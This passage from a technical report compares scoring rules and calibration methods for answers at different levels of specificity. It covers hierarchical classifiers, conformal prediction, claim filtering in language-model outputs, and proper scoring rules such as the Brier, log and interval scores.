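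Plaud and colleagues tested their method with a range of image classifiers on two image collections, whose class hierarchies have 608 and 1,010 leaves. The answer computed for each measure almost always scored better than the alternatives, which included DARTS and the *majority rule* of naming the most specific class with a probability above one half. The gains were small, 1% to 5% for all but one measure. When a classifier is almost certain that an image shows a piano, any sensible rule gives the same label, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the score.

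The choice of rule mattered more when the researchers blurred the images. For one picture of a golden retriever, the best reply for the F-score changed from "golden retriever" to "hunting dog" as the blur increased. The majority rule eventually gave "carnivore", while the most likely leaf was wrong at the two highest blur levels.

### Comparing systems at every threshold

A single threshold gives only one combination of accuracy and specificity, so Valmadre computed the whole trade-off curve for each classifier. For every image, the method lists the classes that no other class beats on both probability and specificity. The classifier's answer moves along this list as the threshold rises. Combining the lists for all images gives the average accuracy and specificity at every threshold.

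Valmadre used photographs of 10,000 species arranged in seven levels. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 score combines information precision and information recall.

| Classifier | F1 score at a threshold of 0.50 | Information recall with 90% of labels correct | Information recall with 95% of labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to tell species apart | 63.7 | 52.4 | 45.9 |
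| Chooses a branch at each level, from the top down | 58.5 | 42.0 | 35.7 |
| Deep RTC, an earlier method for hierarchies | 71.7 | 30.6 | 17.6 |
| Valmadre's method, which penalizes wrong branches more in training | 67.9 | 56.5 | 50.7 |

Deep RTC had the best F1 score of the four systems at a threshold of 0.50, but its labels conveyed the least information when 95% of them had to be correct. A user who needs high accuracy would have picked the wrong system by comparing them only at the 0.50 threshold.

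The classifier trained only on species also beat the top-down one throughout, although it learned nothing about the hierarchy. It calculated a broader class's probability by adding up the probabilities of the species in it. In a separate test, learning fine distinctions improved the coarse answers too. At the third level of the hierarchy, a classifier trained on species was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 82.7% for one trained on that level.

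Valmadre found that naming the most specific class above a confidence threshold gave a better trade-off than maximizing expected information, which is DARTS with λ at 0. Deng and colleagues had found the reverse when they compared DARTS with the same kind of threshold rule, but they counted information only from correct labels, which is exactly what DARTS maximizes at a given accuracy. Valmadre's measure, information recall, also gives partial credit to wrong labels. Neither result shows that one way of choosing labels is better for every purpose.

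Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, extended the comparison to 1,115 ImageNet classifiers. They describe a brain scan for which a program gives each of three malignant tumor types a probability of 0.33. If the program can only name a type or abstain, it would abstain under most confidence thresholds, even though it gives a 99% probability that the tumor is malignant.

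A risk-coverage curve plots *risk*, the share of labels that are wrong, against *coverage*, which here means the average specificity of the labels. One classifier had a risk of 13% when it named a leaf every time. With a confidence threshold of 0.77, its risk fell to 4% and its coverage was still 80%. The area under the curve summarizes a system's performance over all thresholds, and smaller is better.

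Their *Climbing* rule starts at the most likely leaf and moves up the hierarchy until it reaches a class whose probability meets the threshold. Compared with naming a leaf or abstaining, this rule reduced the area by 15% on average, while naming the most specific class above the threshold reduced it by 7%. For six classifiers trained to recognize species, the reductions were 24% and 10%.

This result is puzzling under level-by-level scoring, because the rule that did worse gives the best reply when the threshold is at least one half. Suppose a program gives "car" a probability of 0.40 and each of six animals 0.10. With a threshold of 0.50, the best reply is "animal", at 0.60. Climbing starts from "car", moves up to "vehicle", which also has only 0.40, and ends at the root. Goren and colleagues suggest that Climbing does better in practice because most classifiers are trained to pick leaves,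 so the most likely leaf is a useful starting point. The derivation also assumes accurate probabilities, but small errors in the leaves can add up in the classes above them. Finally, the curves include thresholds below one half and measure something other than a level-by-level score.

Goren and colleagues also propose a way to choose the threshold for an accuracy target. The program finds the lowest threshold at which its reply becomes correct for each of several thousand images with known labels. For a 95% target, it then picks a threshold high enough to make the reply correct on about 95% of those images. The method uses ideas from conformal prediction, which gives guarantees about error rates. The table compares the method's results with those of DARTS, averaged over the 1,115 classifiers.

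| Target accuracy | Average miss, DARTS (percentage points) | Average miss, new method (percentage points) | Coverage, DARTS | Coverage, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The new method came closer than DARTS to every accuracy target, and at 99% it kept almost twice as much detail. With one classifier and a 95% target, DARTS labeled every image with the root of the hierarchy. Coverage includes the detail in wrong labels, and DARTS doesn't try to maximize that detail. But at 99% accuracy, there are too few wrong labels for this to explain the difference.

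### Ladders for free-text answers

To score free text level by level, a grader needs a ladder for each question and has to work out which levels a reply gets right. This is easy for dates, because "15 March 1879" includes the year and the decade. It is harder for names, because the grader may need facts that the reply doesn't state. On GRANOLA QA's ladder for Alistair MacLean, the reply "an English novelist" is right at the level of "a novelist" and wrong at the level of "a Scottish novelist". To grade "Ian Fleming" the same way, the grader has to know that Fleming was an English novelist. A flat penalty is simpler to apply here, because the grader only has to establish that the reply is false.

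Some knowledge also doesn't fit the levels of a hierarchy. Suppose someone knows that a person was born at midnight on New Year's Eve, and thinks 31 December 1879 and 1 January 1880 are equally likely. Each possible day, year and decade has a probability of 0.50. Under level-by-level scoring with t = 0.75, the best reply is "the 1800s", although the answerer has narrowed the date to two days. With a flat penalty, the grader can measure the specificity of any range of dates, so "31 December 1879 or 1 January 1880" would earn 0.95 points.

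Plaud and colleagues' F-scores can grade such a reply without measuring the span, because they allow a reply to name several classes. When β is 1, naming both days scores 0.77, naming one of them scores 0.70 on average, and naming the century scores 0.57.

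## Conformal prediction and guaranteed error rates

A scoring rule fixes the points for each reply, and the error rate then depends on how the answerer responds. With *conformal prediction*, the designer instead chooses an error rate, and the method determines how vague the answers must be to stay within it. *Coverage* is how often a set of candidate answers contains the correct answer.

### How split conformal prediction works

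*Split conformal prediction*, a standard version, needs a *calibration set* of questions with known answers that the developer did not use for training. It has four steps:

1. Choose a *nonconformity score*, which is higher when a candidate fits the model's prediction less well. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate.
2. Compute this score for the true answer to each of the n calibration questions, and sort the scores from low to high.
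3. Multiply n + 1 by the target coverage and round up to get a whole number k. The k-th smallest score is the cutoff.
4. For a new question, return every candidate whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the true answers to nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.80 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.75. The model then gives options A to D of a new question probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the same as the student in the earlier examples. Their scores are 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, so the method returns A and B.

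| Target coverage | Cutoff | Options returned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 (fifth score) | none |
| 70% | 0.55 (seventh) | A |
| 80% | 0.75 (eighth) | A, B |
| 90% | 0.90 (ninth) | A, B, C |
| 95% | none, because there is no tenth score | all four |

The guarantee requires the nine calibration questions and the new question to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the ten is equally likely. The true answer to the new question is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the returned set contains it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states that coverage is at least the target and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions. This maximum excess is 10 percentage points with nine calibration questions and 0.1 with 999.

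The guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A bad model gives true answers high nonconformity scores, which raises the cutoff and makes the sets larger. But the guarantee depends on exchangeability, which fails if users ask harder questions than those in the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conformal methods on language models that answer from reference texts and found that the guarantee failed when the data changed or distractors were added.

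Coverage is also only an average. A system that covers the truth on 99% of easy questions and 63% of hard ones has 90% coverage if three quarters of the questions are easy. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single cutoff for texts about both inventions and landmarks. Coverage was on target overall but too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. They then rescaled the scores using an estimate of the cutoff each prompt needed, which brought coverage for both topics closer to the target.

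No method can remove this limitation entirely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when the inputs are continuous and the answers are numbers, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the data look like, must return an infinitely wide range at least 90% of the time.

### Choosing a level on an answer ladder

A coarse answer corresponds to a large prediction set. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) treats each reply as the set of all statements that imply it. The reply "Kentucky" to a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace stands for every place in Kentucky, including the farm where he was born. A reply is correct exactly when its set contains the truth, so a guarantee about coverage is also a guarantee about correctness.

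Calibration can set the confidence threshold for an answer ladder, much as Goren and colleagues did for images. The score for each calibration question is the highest probability the model gave to a false level, because any lower threshold would allow a false answer. If every level was right, the score is 0.

Suppose nine questions about other people's birth dates have scores of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.96. For a target of 70%, the cutoff is 0.75, and the model should reply "1879", which has probability 0.80. For 80%, the cutoff is 0.85 and the reply is "the 1870s". For 90%, the cutoff is 0.96 and the reply is "the 1800s". For 95%, the model has to abstain.

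If the model's probabilities were accurate, more than 85% of replies above a cutoff of 0.85 would be right. If it takes that cutoff to get 80% right, that is a sign the model is overconfident. Calibration corrects overconfidence on average.

### Returning classes from a hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025), den Hengst, Blin and colleagues allow a reply to name several classes at different levels. For a photograph of food, the program might return "breakfast or sandwich". It measures the cost of a reply as

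number of classes named + β × number of leaves they cover

A larger β penalizes broad classes more. The program divides all the leaves among non-overlapping classes in many different ways and calibrates a separate conformal predictor for each division. For a new input, every predictor produces a set, and the program returns the one with the smallest penalty. Choosing among m sets this way could break the guarantee, so each predictor's error rate is limited to 1/m of the allowed rate.

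The table shows averages for photographs from ImageNet, with 1,000 leaves, a coverage target of 98% and β = 0.04.

| Method | Coverage | Classes named | Leaves covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 98.1% | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| The narrowest class containing the whole standard set | 99.5% | 1.0 | 344.7 | 14.8 |
| Hierarchical method | 98.5% | 4.4 | 92.1 | 8.1 |

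The hierarchical replies are shorter than the standard ones but cover eight times as many leaves on average. The standard deviation is 245 leaves, so a few very broad replies probably account for much of that average. If β were above 0.08, the standard sets in the table would have a lower cost than the hierarchical ones, although the program would then choose different sets. When den Hengst and colleagues dropped the correction for comparing many sets, the cost fell to 4.5, but coverage was 96.3% and missed the target.

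Four annotators compared the two kinds of reply on 500 samples from the image collection and a text collection. They preferred the hierarchical reply in about 71% of the image cases and 57% of the text cases. People apparently value a short reply, even when it rules out fewer possibilities.

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to longer answers. GPT-4 wrote an answer, split it into separate claims and wrote five more answers to the same question. A claim's confidence score rose with the number of these extra answers that repeated it. The program then deleted claims that scored below a cutoff and merged the rest. As on the answer ladder, the score for each calibration question was in effect the highest confidence given to a false claim. With a target of 80%, at least 80% of the final answers should contain no false claims.

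Fifty answers from each of three collections were checked by hand. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the method kept around half of the claims. For questions typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the method removed a tenth of the claims. Most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method did not succeed merely by deleting the difficult answers.

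With so few examples, the results depend partly on chance. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on half of the answers and tested on the other half. The share of fully correct answers averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. A developer who calibrates once on 25 questions could therefore fall well short of the promised rate.

Deleting claims can also discard partial knowledge. GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gave a full date of birth, and the filtered version didn't mention his birth. Keeping the year might have been safe, but the method had no coarser claim to use instead.

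In an argument, deleting one step can leave later steps without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that judging claims independently works for biographies but not for reasoning, and describes earlier work that keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that step depends on. That method needs to know how the claims depend on one another. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by drawing whole answers from the high-confidence part of the model's output. Its error rate stayed close to the target, and its answers were more useful than those produced by deletion, especially when claims depended heavily on one another.

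### Rewriting answers less precisely

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme replace a doubtful answer with a vaguer one. They asked the small model Llama 3 8B each SimpleQA question 100 times, and GPT-4o grouped replies that meant the same thing. Their method starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of similarity. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because nearby years are easier to describe together. For each successive group, GPT-4o then writes a statement that fits the answers in the group and excludes the rest.

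The first answer for Pepi Litman's birthplace was "Kiev". The next was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and the last was the same without "central or eastern".

The cutoff is the minimum share of the 100 replies that a statement must include. Split conformal prediction is simplest when each answer is strictly more general than the one before, but a language model's rewrites don't always meet this condition. Jiang and colleagues therefore used Learn-Then-Test, a related method that tests many cutoffs on calibration questions and keeps those whose error rate is, with high confidence, below a limit.

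Accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer, both on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, and stayed within the guaranteed range on the test questions. Prompting Llama to be less specific worked less well. Llama often replaced names with "someone" or "something", and its accuracy did not match the requested level of confidence.

Jiang and colleagues also report that their approach let a small model beat GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy on SimpleQA. But they changed the grading instructions to accept answers less specific than the reference. This change gives vague answers the same advantage that GRANOLA QA's accuracy measure gives them, so the comparison does not show that the small model has more factual knowledge.

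They then trained Llama on the rewrites. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level they show. For "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", it gave the full date at the lowest level and the year at the next. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which is hard to get wrong but tells the reader almost nothing.

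### Coverage as a grade

On a test with known answers, a model's coverage is the share of its replies that are true. Grading by coverage therefore gives full credit to any true reply, which favors the vaguest replies.

A system can meet a coverage target without looking at the question. To reach 90%, it can return every possible answer 90% of the time and no answer otherwise. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes this method. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a version that makes useless predictions, alternating infinite and empty ranges on a fixed schedule, yet hits the target exactly at the end of each cycle.

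Coverage can't rank systems that apply conformal prediction correctly either. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that any departure from the target coverage must come from chance or a programming mistake, so it recommends comparing methods by the average size of their prediction sets.

Empty replies cause a similar problem when a program filters claims. An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee counts it as correct. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters image descriptions and limits the average share of false claims instead, but it also assigns empty answers zero risk. Chen and colleagues found that high targets often produced empty or nearly useless answers. They propose reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many of those are fully correct.

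One safe claim, such as that Einstein was a person, would satisfy both measures. Chen and colleagues' other proposal, *sufficient correctness*, is harder to satisfy because the remaining text must contain enough correct information to answer the question. For a birth date, however, the grader still has to decide whether the year is enough.

### Which measures of set size mislead

In *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) compared ten measures of how narrow prediction sets are. They asked which sets would score best if the true probabilities were known. Under four of the measures, which they call *probabilistic*, the best method is to rank labels by their probabilities. Two of these four count the labels in a set, either all of them or only the false ones. The other two add up p-values, which measure how well each label fits the earlier data.

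The other six measures can reward odd behavior when there are more than two labels. One of them is the share of sets that contain more than one label, where lower is better. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the target coverage is 80%. The natural reply is to name the first two labels every time, so 100% of its sets have more than one label. A program could instead name all three labels 60% of the time and only the first label the other 40%. Its coverage is also 80% (0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80), and it scores better because only 60% of its sets have more than one label. But it names 2.2 labels on average instead of 2, and it treats the second and third labels alike even though the second is more likely.

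Vovk and colleagues compare such measures to improper scoring rules, under which people can gain by misreporting their probabilities. They avoid the words "proper" and "improper" for their own measures because some of the six may still prove useful. The choice of measure also affected results on a real dataset of 2,007 handwritten digits. Programs that ranked labels by estimated probability generally did better under one of the four probabilistic measures, while those that singled out the most likely label generally did better under one of the other six.

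For a given error rate, the sets with the fewest labels on average provably consist of the labels whose probability exceeds a cutoff that is the same for all questions. Penalizing each candidate by a fixed amount favors the same sets, with that amount as the cutoff.

Average size can still mislead when a program's sets are not the best possible. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "up to four years". Bob tells a random 75% of patients "up to five years" and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both have 60% coverage, but Bob's average range is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years, shorter than Alice's four.

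Min and colleagues distorted ten data sets to imitate a badly fitting model, then applied Bob's trick, which shortened the average range in nine of them. In a separate classification test, the trick looked better on seven of Vovk and colleagues' ten measures. Min and colleagues propose repeating the prediction for the same input and measuring how much the size of the set varies. This detects random choices, but any program without randomness gets a perfect result, however poor its predictions.

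Scoring each reply separately removes the incentive to randomize. Suppose a range earns 1 point if it contains the truth and loses 0.10 points for each year of its length. Alice then expects 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 points. Bob expects 0.30 from each five-year reply and 0 from the others, for an average of 0.225. He would do better by saying "up to five years" to everyone. Randomizing never helps, because the average of two expected scores can't exceed the higher one.

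Average specificity has the same weakness if it includes false answers. Someone who is 99% sure that Einstein was born in the 1800s, and knows nothing more, could give that answer 91% of the time and invent an exact date the other 9%. About 90% of the replies would be true, and the average specificity of all replies would rise from 0.18 to 0.25. If false replies counted as zero, the average would instead fall to 0.16. Ranking systems by this second average at a fixed accuracy uses the same objective as DARTS.

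### Setting the cutoff and scoring the reply

A developer can use calibration to decide when a system should back off, but that decision should account for the separate rule the grader uses to score answers. A coverage target, like the accuracy target in DARTS, applies only on average. Suppose a model is 99% sure of the year for half of the people in a test and 81% sure for the rest. Giving the year every time achieves 90% accuracy, but under level-by-level scoring with t = 0.90, it lowers the expected score on every answer about the second half. Instead of aiming for a coverage target, the developer should choose the cutoff with the highest average score on the calibration questions.

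Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* and added a limit on errors. Their program keeps each claim in an answer, replaces it with a coarser one or deletes it. If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't support the stated year, the program can drop the year and keep the rest of the claim. A supported claim scores 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form, a deleted claim scores 0, and an unsupported claim scores -1.

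The program has separate confidence cutoffs for original and coarser claims. Huang and colleagues considered only pairs of cutoffs for which they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the claims kept were unsupported. They then chose the one that scored highest on the calibration data. They do not call this a full conformal guarantee, because they used the same data to check the limit and to choose the cutoffs. The table gives results for 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 made in response to 2,280 prompts.

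| Method | Claims kept in some form | Supported claims among those kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold each whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete, cutoffs fixed in advance | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen or delete, calibrated cutoffs | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

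Calibration mattered more than the option to coarsen claims. With fixed cutoffs, the program made fewer errors but removed so much detail that it scored lower than simple deletion. After the cutoffs were calibrated, it scored 0.011 points per claim higher than deletion, a small gain that depends on valuing a coarse claim at 0.6.

The error limit probably had little influence on the result. Only 7.7% of the claims in the original answers were unsupported, so a program that changed nothing would almost certainly have met the 10% limit. The incentive to remove unsupported claims came from the scoring rule, which penalized them.

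## Scoring stated probabilities at coarse and fine levels

Most of the rules so far grade only the answer, so a lucky guess at a birth date scores as much as real knowledge. A grader can also ask for a probability, as de Finetti proposed for examinations, and score a reply such as "14 March 1879, 50% sure". This requires a proper scoring rule, under which answerers expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If stating any other probability gives a lower expected score, the rule is *strictly proper*.

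### The Brier and logarithmic scores

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits one of the two best-known proper rules to Brier (1950) and the other to Good (1952). Much of the later literature builds on a 2007 article by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery.

Suppose someone makes a claim and states a probability r that it is true. The *Brier score* is a loss, so lower is better. It is (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false. If the answerer really believes that the claim has probability p, the expected loss is

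p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on r, and it is smallest when r = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Someone who is 50% sure of the day expects a loss of 0.25 if they report 50% and 0.41 if they report 90%.

The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is log r if the claim is true and log(1 − r) if it is false. Higher scores are better. The expected score is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the best report is again r = p. With logarithms in base 2, the score is in *bits*.

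The Brier loss never exceeds 1, but the log score has no lower limit. Giving a false claim 99.9% scores about −10 bits, and giving it 100% scores minus infinity. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions critics who object to this unbounded penalty and to the score's sensitivity to small changes in the stated probabilities. It also cites a 1979 proof by Bernardo that the log score is essentially the only proper rule that is *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Locality helps when a question has thousands of possible answers, because the grader needs only the probability of the true one.

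### Proper rules as combinations of thresholds

A threshold rule asks only whether the answerer's confidence is above t. In level-by-level scoring, for example, a level gains 1 − t points if it is right and loses t if it is wrong. Someone who states 80% for the year in effect accepts this bet at every threshold below 0.80 and declines it at every threshold above. Adding up the accepted bets with equal weight, and doubling the total, gives

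2r − r² if the claim is true, and −r² if it is false

At a stated probability of r = 0.80, a true claim scores 0.96 and a false one scores −0.64. Each score is the negative of the Brier loss, plus one point if the claim is true. That extra point doesn't depend on r, so the answerer has the same incentive to be honest as under the Brier score.

Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of threshold rules, and proper rules differ only in the weights. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) describe this general result in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* and credit it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Schervish (1989). The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1, so it penalizes false certainty heavily.

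A designer who knows how much harm an error does can use the single threshold that fits that harm. A combination of thresholds makes more sense when users need different levels of confidence. A system that scores at least as well as another at every threshold also does so under every proper rule. Ehm and colleagues therefore recommend plotting average scores across all thresholds. If the curves of two systems cross, the choice of rule can determine which ranks higher.

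### Splitting a fine answer into levels

A day lies within a year, so the probability of the day is the probability of the year multiplied by the probability of the day given the year. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

log P(day) = log P(year) + log P(day given year)

In the birth date example, the answerer gives the year a probability of 0.80 and the day 0.50, so the probability of the day given the year is 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. If the day is right, the log score is log₂ 0.50 = −1.00 bits, made up of −0.32 for the year and −0.68 for the day given the year. The same method gives separate scores for the decade and century.

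The Brier score doesn't split like this. When the stated day is right, its loss is 0.25, but the losses for the year and for the day given the year are 0.04 and 0.14, which add up to 0.18. A grader who uses the log score, which does split, can give credit for each level of the answer without counting any knowledge twice.

### The trap when answerers choose their own claim

Proper scoring rules assume that the grader chooses the event, such as rain tomorrow. When someone answers a question in their own words, they choose both the claim and its probability. Someone who honestly assigns probability p to a claim expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for naming the day, 0.16 for the year, 0.05 for the decade and 0.01 for the century. The vaguest claim has the lowest expected loss, so the rule encourages honest probabilities but also rewards uninformative claims. The log score has the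 same defect, with an expected loss of 1 bit for the day and 0.08 bits for the century.

An absurd claim can also score perfectly, as "Einstein was born on 3 July 1912, 0% sure" does with a Brier loss of zero. The score measures how well people know their own uncertainty about a claim, so anyone can score well by choosing claims they have no uncertainty about.

One solution is for the grader to ask for a probability at every level of a fixed ladder, which removes the choice. Another is to compare the stated probability with a *baseline* q, the probability that the claim would have for someone who knows nothing in particular about the question. The score is then

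log₂(p/q) if the claim is true, and log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is false

where p is now the stated probability. The grader sets q, so subtracting its log score doesn't affect which probability is best to state. The answerer should still be honest, and stating p = q always scores 0, the same as abstaining. The table uses the 1,000-year window from earlier, in which every day is equally likely.

| Claim | Honest probability | Expected Brier loss | Baseline q | Expected score against the baseline (bits) |
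|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0000027 | 8.2 |
| 1879 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 7.3 |
| the 1870s | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6.0 |
| the 1800s | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| in the last 1,000 years | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A forecaster who names a day with 50% confidence gains 17.48 bits if it is correct and loses 1.00 if it is wrong. If half of these answers are correct, the average score is 8.2 bits. Stating 90% confidence in the same answers raises the gain to 18.33 bits but also raises the loss to 3.32, so the average falls to 7.5.

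This rule passes both tests set out at the start of the report. If the probability of the day falls to 0.05, the day is worth only 0.6 bits and the year becomes the best claim. If that probability rises to 0.98, the day is worth 18 bits.

This rule still rewards long shots generously. When q is small, the expected score is close to p × log₂(1/q), minus at most 1 bit. Without that subtraction, it would match the credit-only rule for hierarchies, so the thresholds are similar. The day is the best claim when its probability is above about 0.45, compared with 0.43 under the credit-only rule. Someone who gives the century a probability of 0.60 and the decade 0.35 should still name the decade, for an expected 1.4 bits instead of 1.1, but should also say they are only 35% sure. Stating the probability protects readers who see it, but not those who see only the decade.

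Scoring all the levels together avoids having to choose one. The answerer states 99% for the century, 95% for the decade, 80% for the year and 50% for the day, and the grader spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other dates at each level. By the chain rule, the expected score is 3.2 bits for the century, 2.9 for the decade, 2.1 for the year and 3.5 for the day, or 11.7 in total. This is more than any single claim can score, so the answerer has no reason to leave out coarse or fine levels. Adding separate scores for the four claims would give 24.7 bits, because it would count the century four times.

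This version gives near misses a high score. If the true date is 15 March 1879, the reply still scores 8.2 bits, but it loses 6.5 bits if the birth was in another century. As with tree distance, this suits a historian better than someone filling in a form.

### Setting the baseline

The answerer must not choose q. Halving q adds one bit to the score of every true claim and barely lowers the score of a false one, so answerers would set it as low as they could.

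A careless grader can also award unearned points. Suppose 90% of the people in a test were born in the 1900s, but the grader uses the 1,000-year window and gives every century a baseline of 0.1. A program that answers "the 1900s, 90% sure" to every question would average 2.5 bits without reading any of the names. If the grader set the baseline for the 1900s to 0.9, the program would average 0.

One safeguard is to compare forecasts with base rates from past data. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasting, compares models with a coin flip, a rolling average of recent outcomes and a simple rule that follows recent price movements. A grader of birth dates could similarly use the distribution of dates in a large biographical database.

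Baseline probabilities are harder to set for free-text claims. If a language model estimates the baseline q for "a Scottish novelist", an answerer can look for claims that are well known but that the model rates as unlikely. Each tenfold underestimate of q adds 3.3 bits to the expected score of a claim that is certain to be true, and half as much to that of a claim that is 50% likely. Underestimates therefore help safe claims most, which brings back part of the original trap. Setting the ladder before anyone answers limits this, because answerers can't then search for claims with poorly estimated baselines.

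### Ranges for numerical answers

Numbers allow a different approach, in which the grader fixes the confidence level and the answerer gives a range. For a range with confidence 1 − α, the *interval score*, which Winkler introduced in 1972, is

width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside it

Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and each unit of distance outside the range adds 10 to the score. If the range given for a birth year is 1875 to 1885, the score is 10 when the true year is 1879 and 10 + 10 × 2 = 30 when it is 1887. The range 1878 to 1880 would score 2 in the first case but 2 + 10 × 7 = 72 in the second.

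Moving the upper end out by a year adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 2/α if the truth lies beyond it, so the move is worthwhile as long as the probability of that is above α/2. The lower end works the same way, so the best 80% range leaves a 10% chance on each side. The interval score doesn't encourage enormous ranges, as coverage does, and a near miss adds only a small penalty, which isn't true of a flat penalty.

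The interval score can give two different ranges the same expected score. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) gives an example in which a count is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For an 80% range, "1 to 2" and "0 to 3" both have an expected score of 3, although the first contains the true count 80% of the time and the second always does. Ties like this arise because the probability is concentrated on a few whole numbers.

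### Which ranges a score can elicit

A property of someone's beliefs is *elicitable* if some scoring rule makes reporting it truthfully the uniquely best policy. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes a proper rule for ranges as one that rewards people for giving the range they believe has the required probability. But many ranges have the same probability. Brehmer and Gneiting compare several more precise requests:

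| Request | Elicitable? |
|---|---|
| A range that leaves equal probability on each side | Yes, with the interval score among others |
| The range of a fixed width most likely to contain the truth | Yes, by counting hits and misses |
| Any range just wide enough to have the required probability | No |
| The shortest range with the required probability | No, unless the possible beliefs are restricted |

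The last result is awkward because "the shortest range you are 90% sure of" sounds like what a grader wants. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives a short proof. Suppose a quantity has a 50% chance of lying between 4 and 6, spread evenly, and a 50% chance of lying between 0 and 1. The shortest range with a probability of one half is then 0 to 1. If we move a tiny amount of probability from the interval between 0 and 1 to the interval between 1 and 2, the length of the shortest range jumps from 1 to 2. But expected scores change only gradually as probabilities change. So if a rule gives length 2 a strictly better expected score after every such move, however small, it can't give length 1 a strictly better expected score before the move.

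A grader should ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the shortest 90% range. A grader can also ask for a decade, because its width is fixed and a hit-or-miss score is enough. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, apart from rescaling, hit-or-miss scoring is essentially the only rule that elicits the best range of a fixed width, so a designer who fixes the level of detail in advance has little choice of scoring rule.

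### How well language models state ranges

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers in powers of ten. When asked for 99% ranges, the models gave ranges that contained the truth about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

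The researchers then widened the ranges with conformal prediction. Coverage rose to about the requested level, and the average interval score fell by 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. The improvement was larger for 99% ranges because the penalty for a miss is 200 per unit, compared with 20 for 90% ranges. Much of the original loss therefore came from misjudged uncertainty, and widening the ranges reduced it without the models knowing anything more about pennies.

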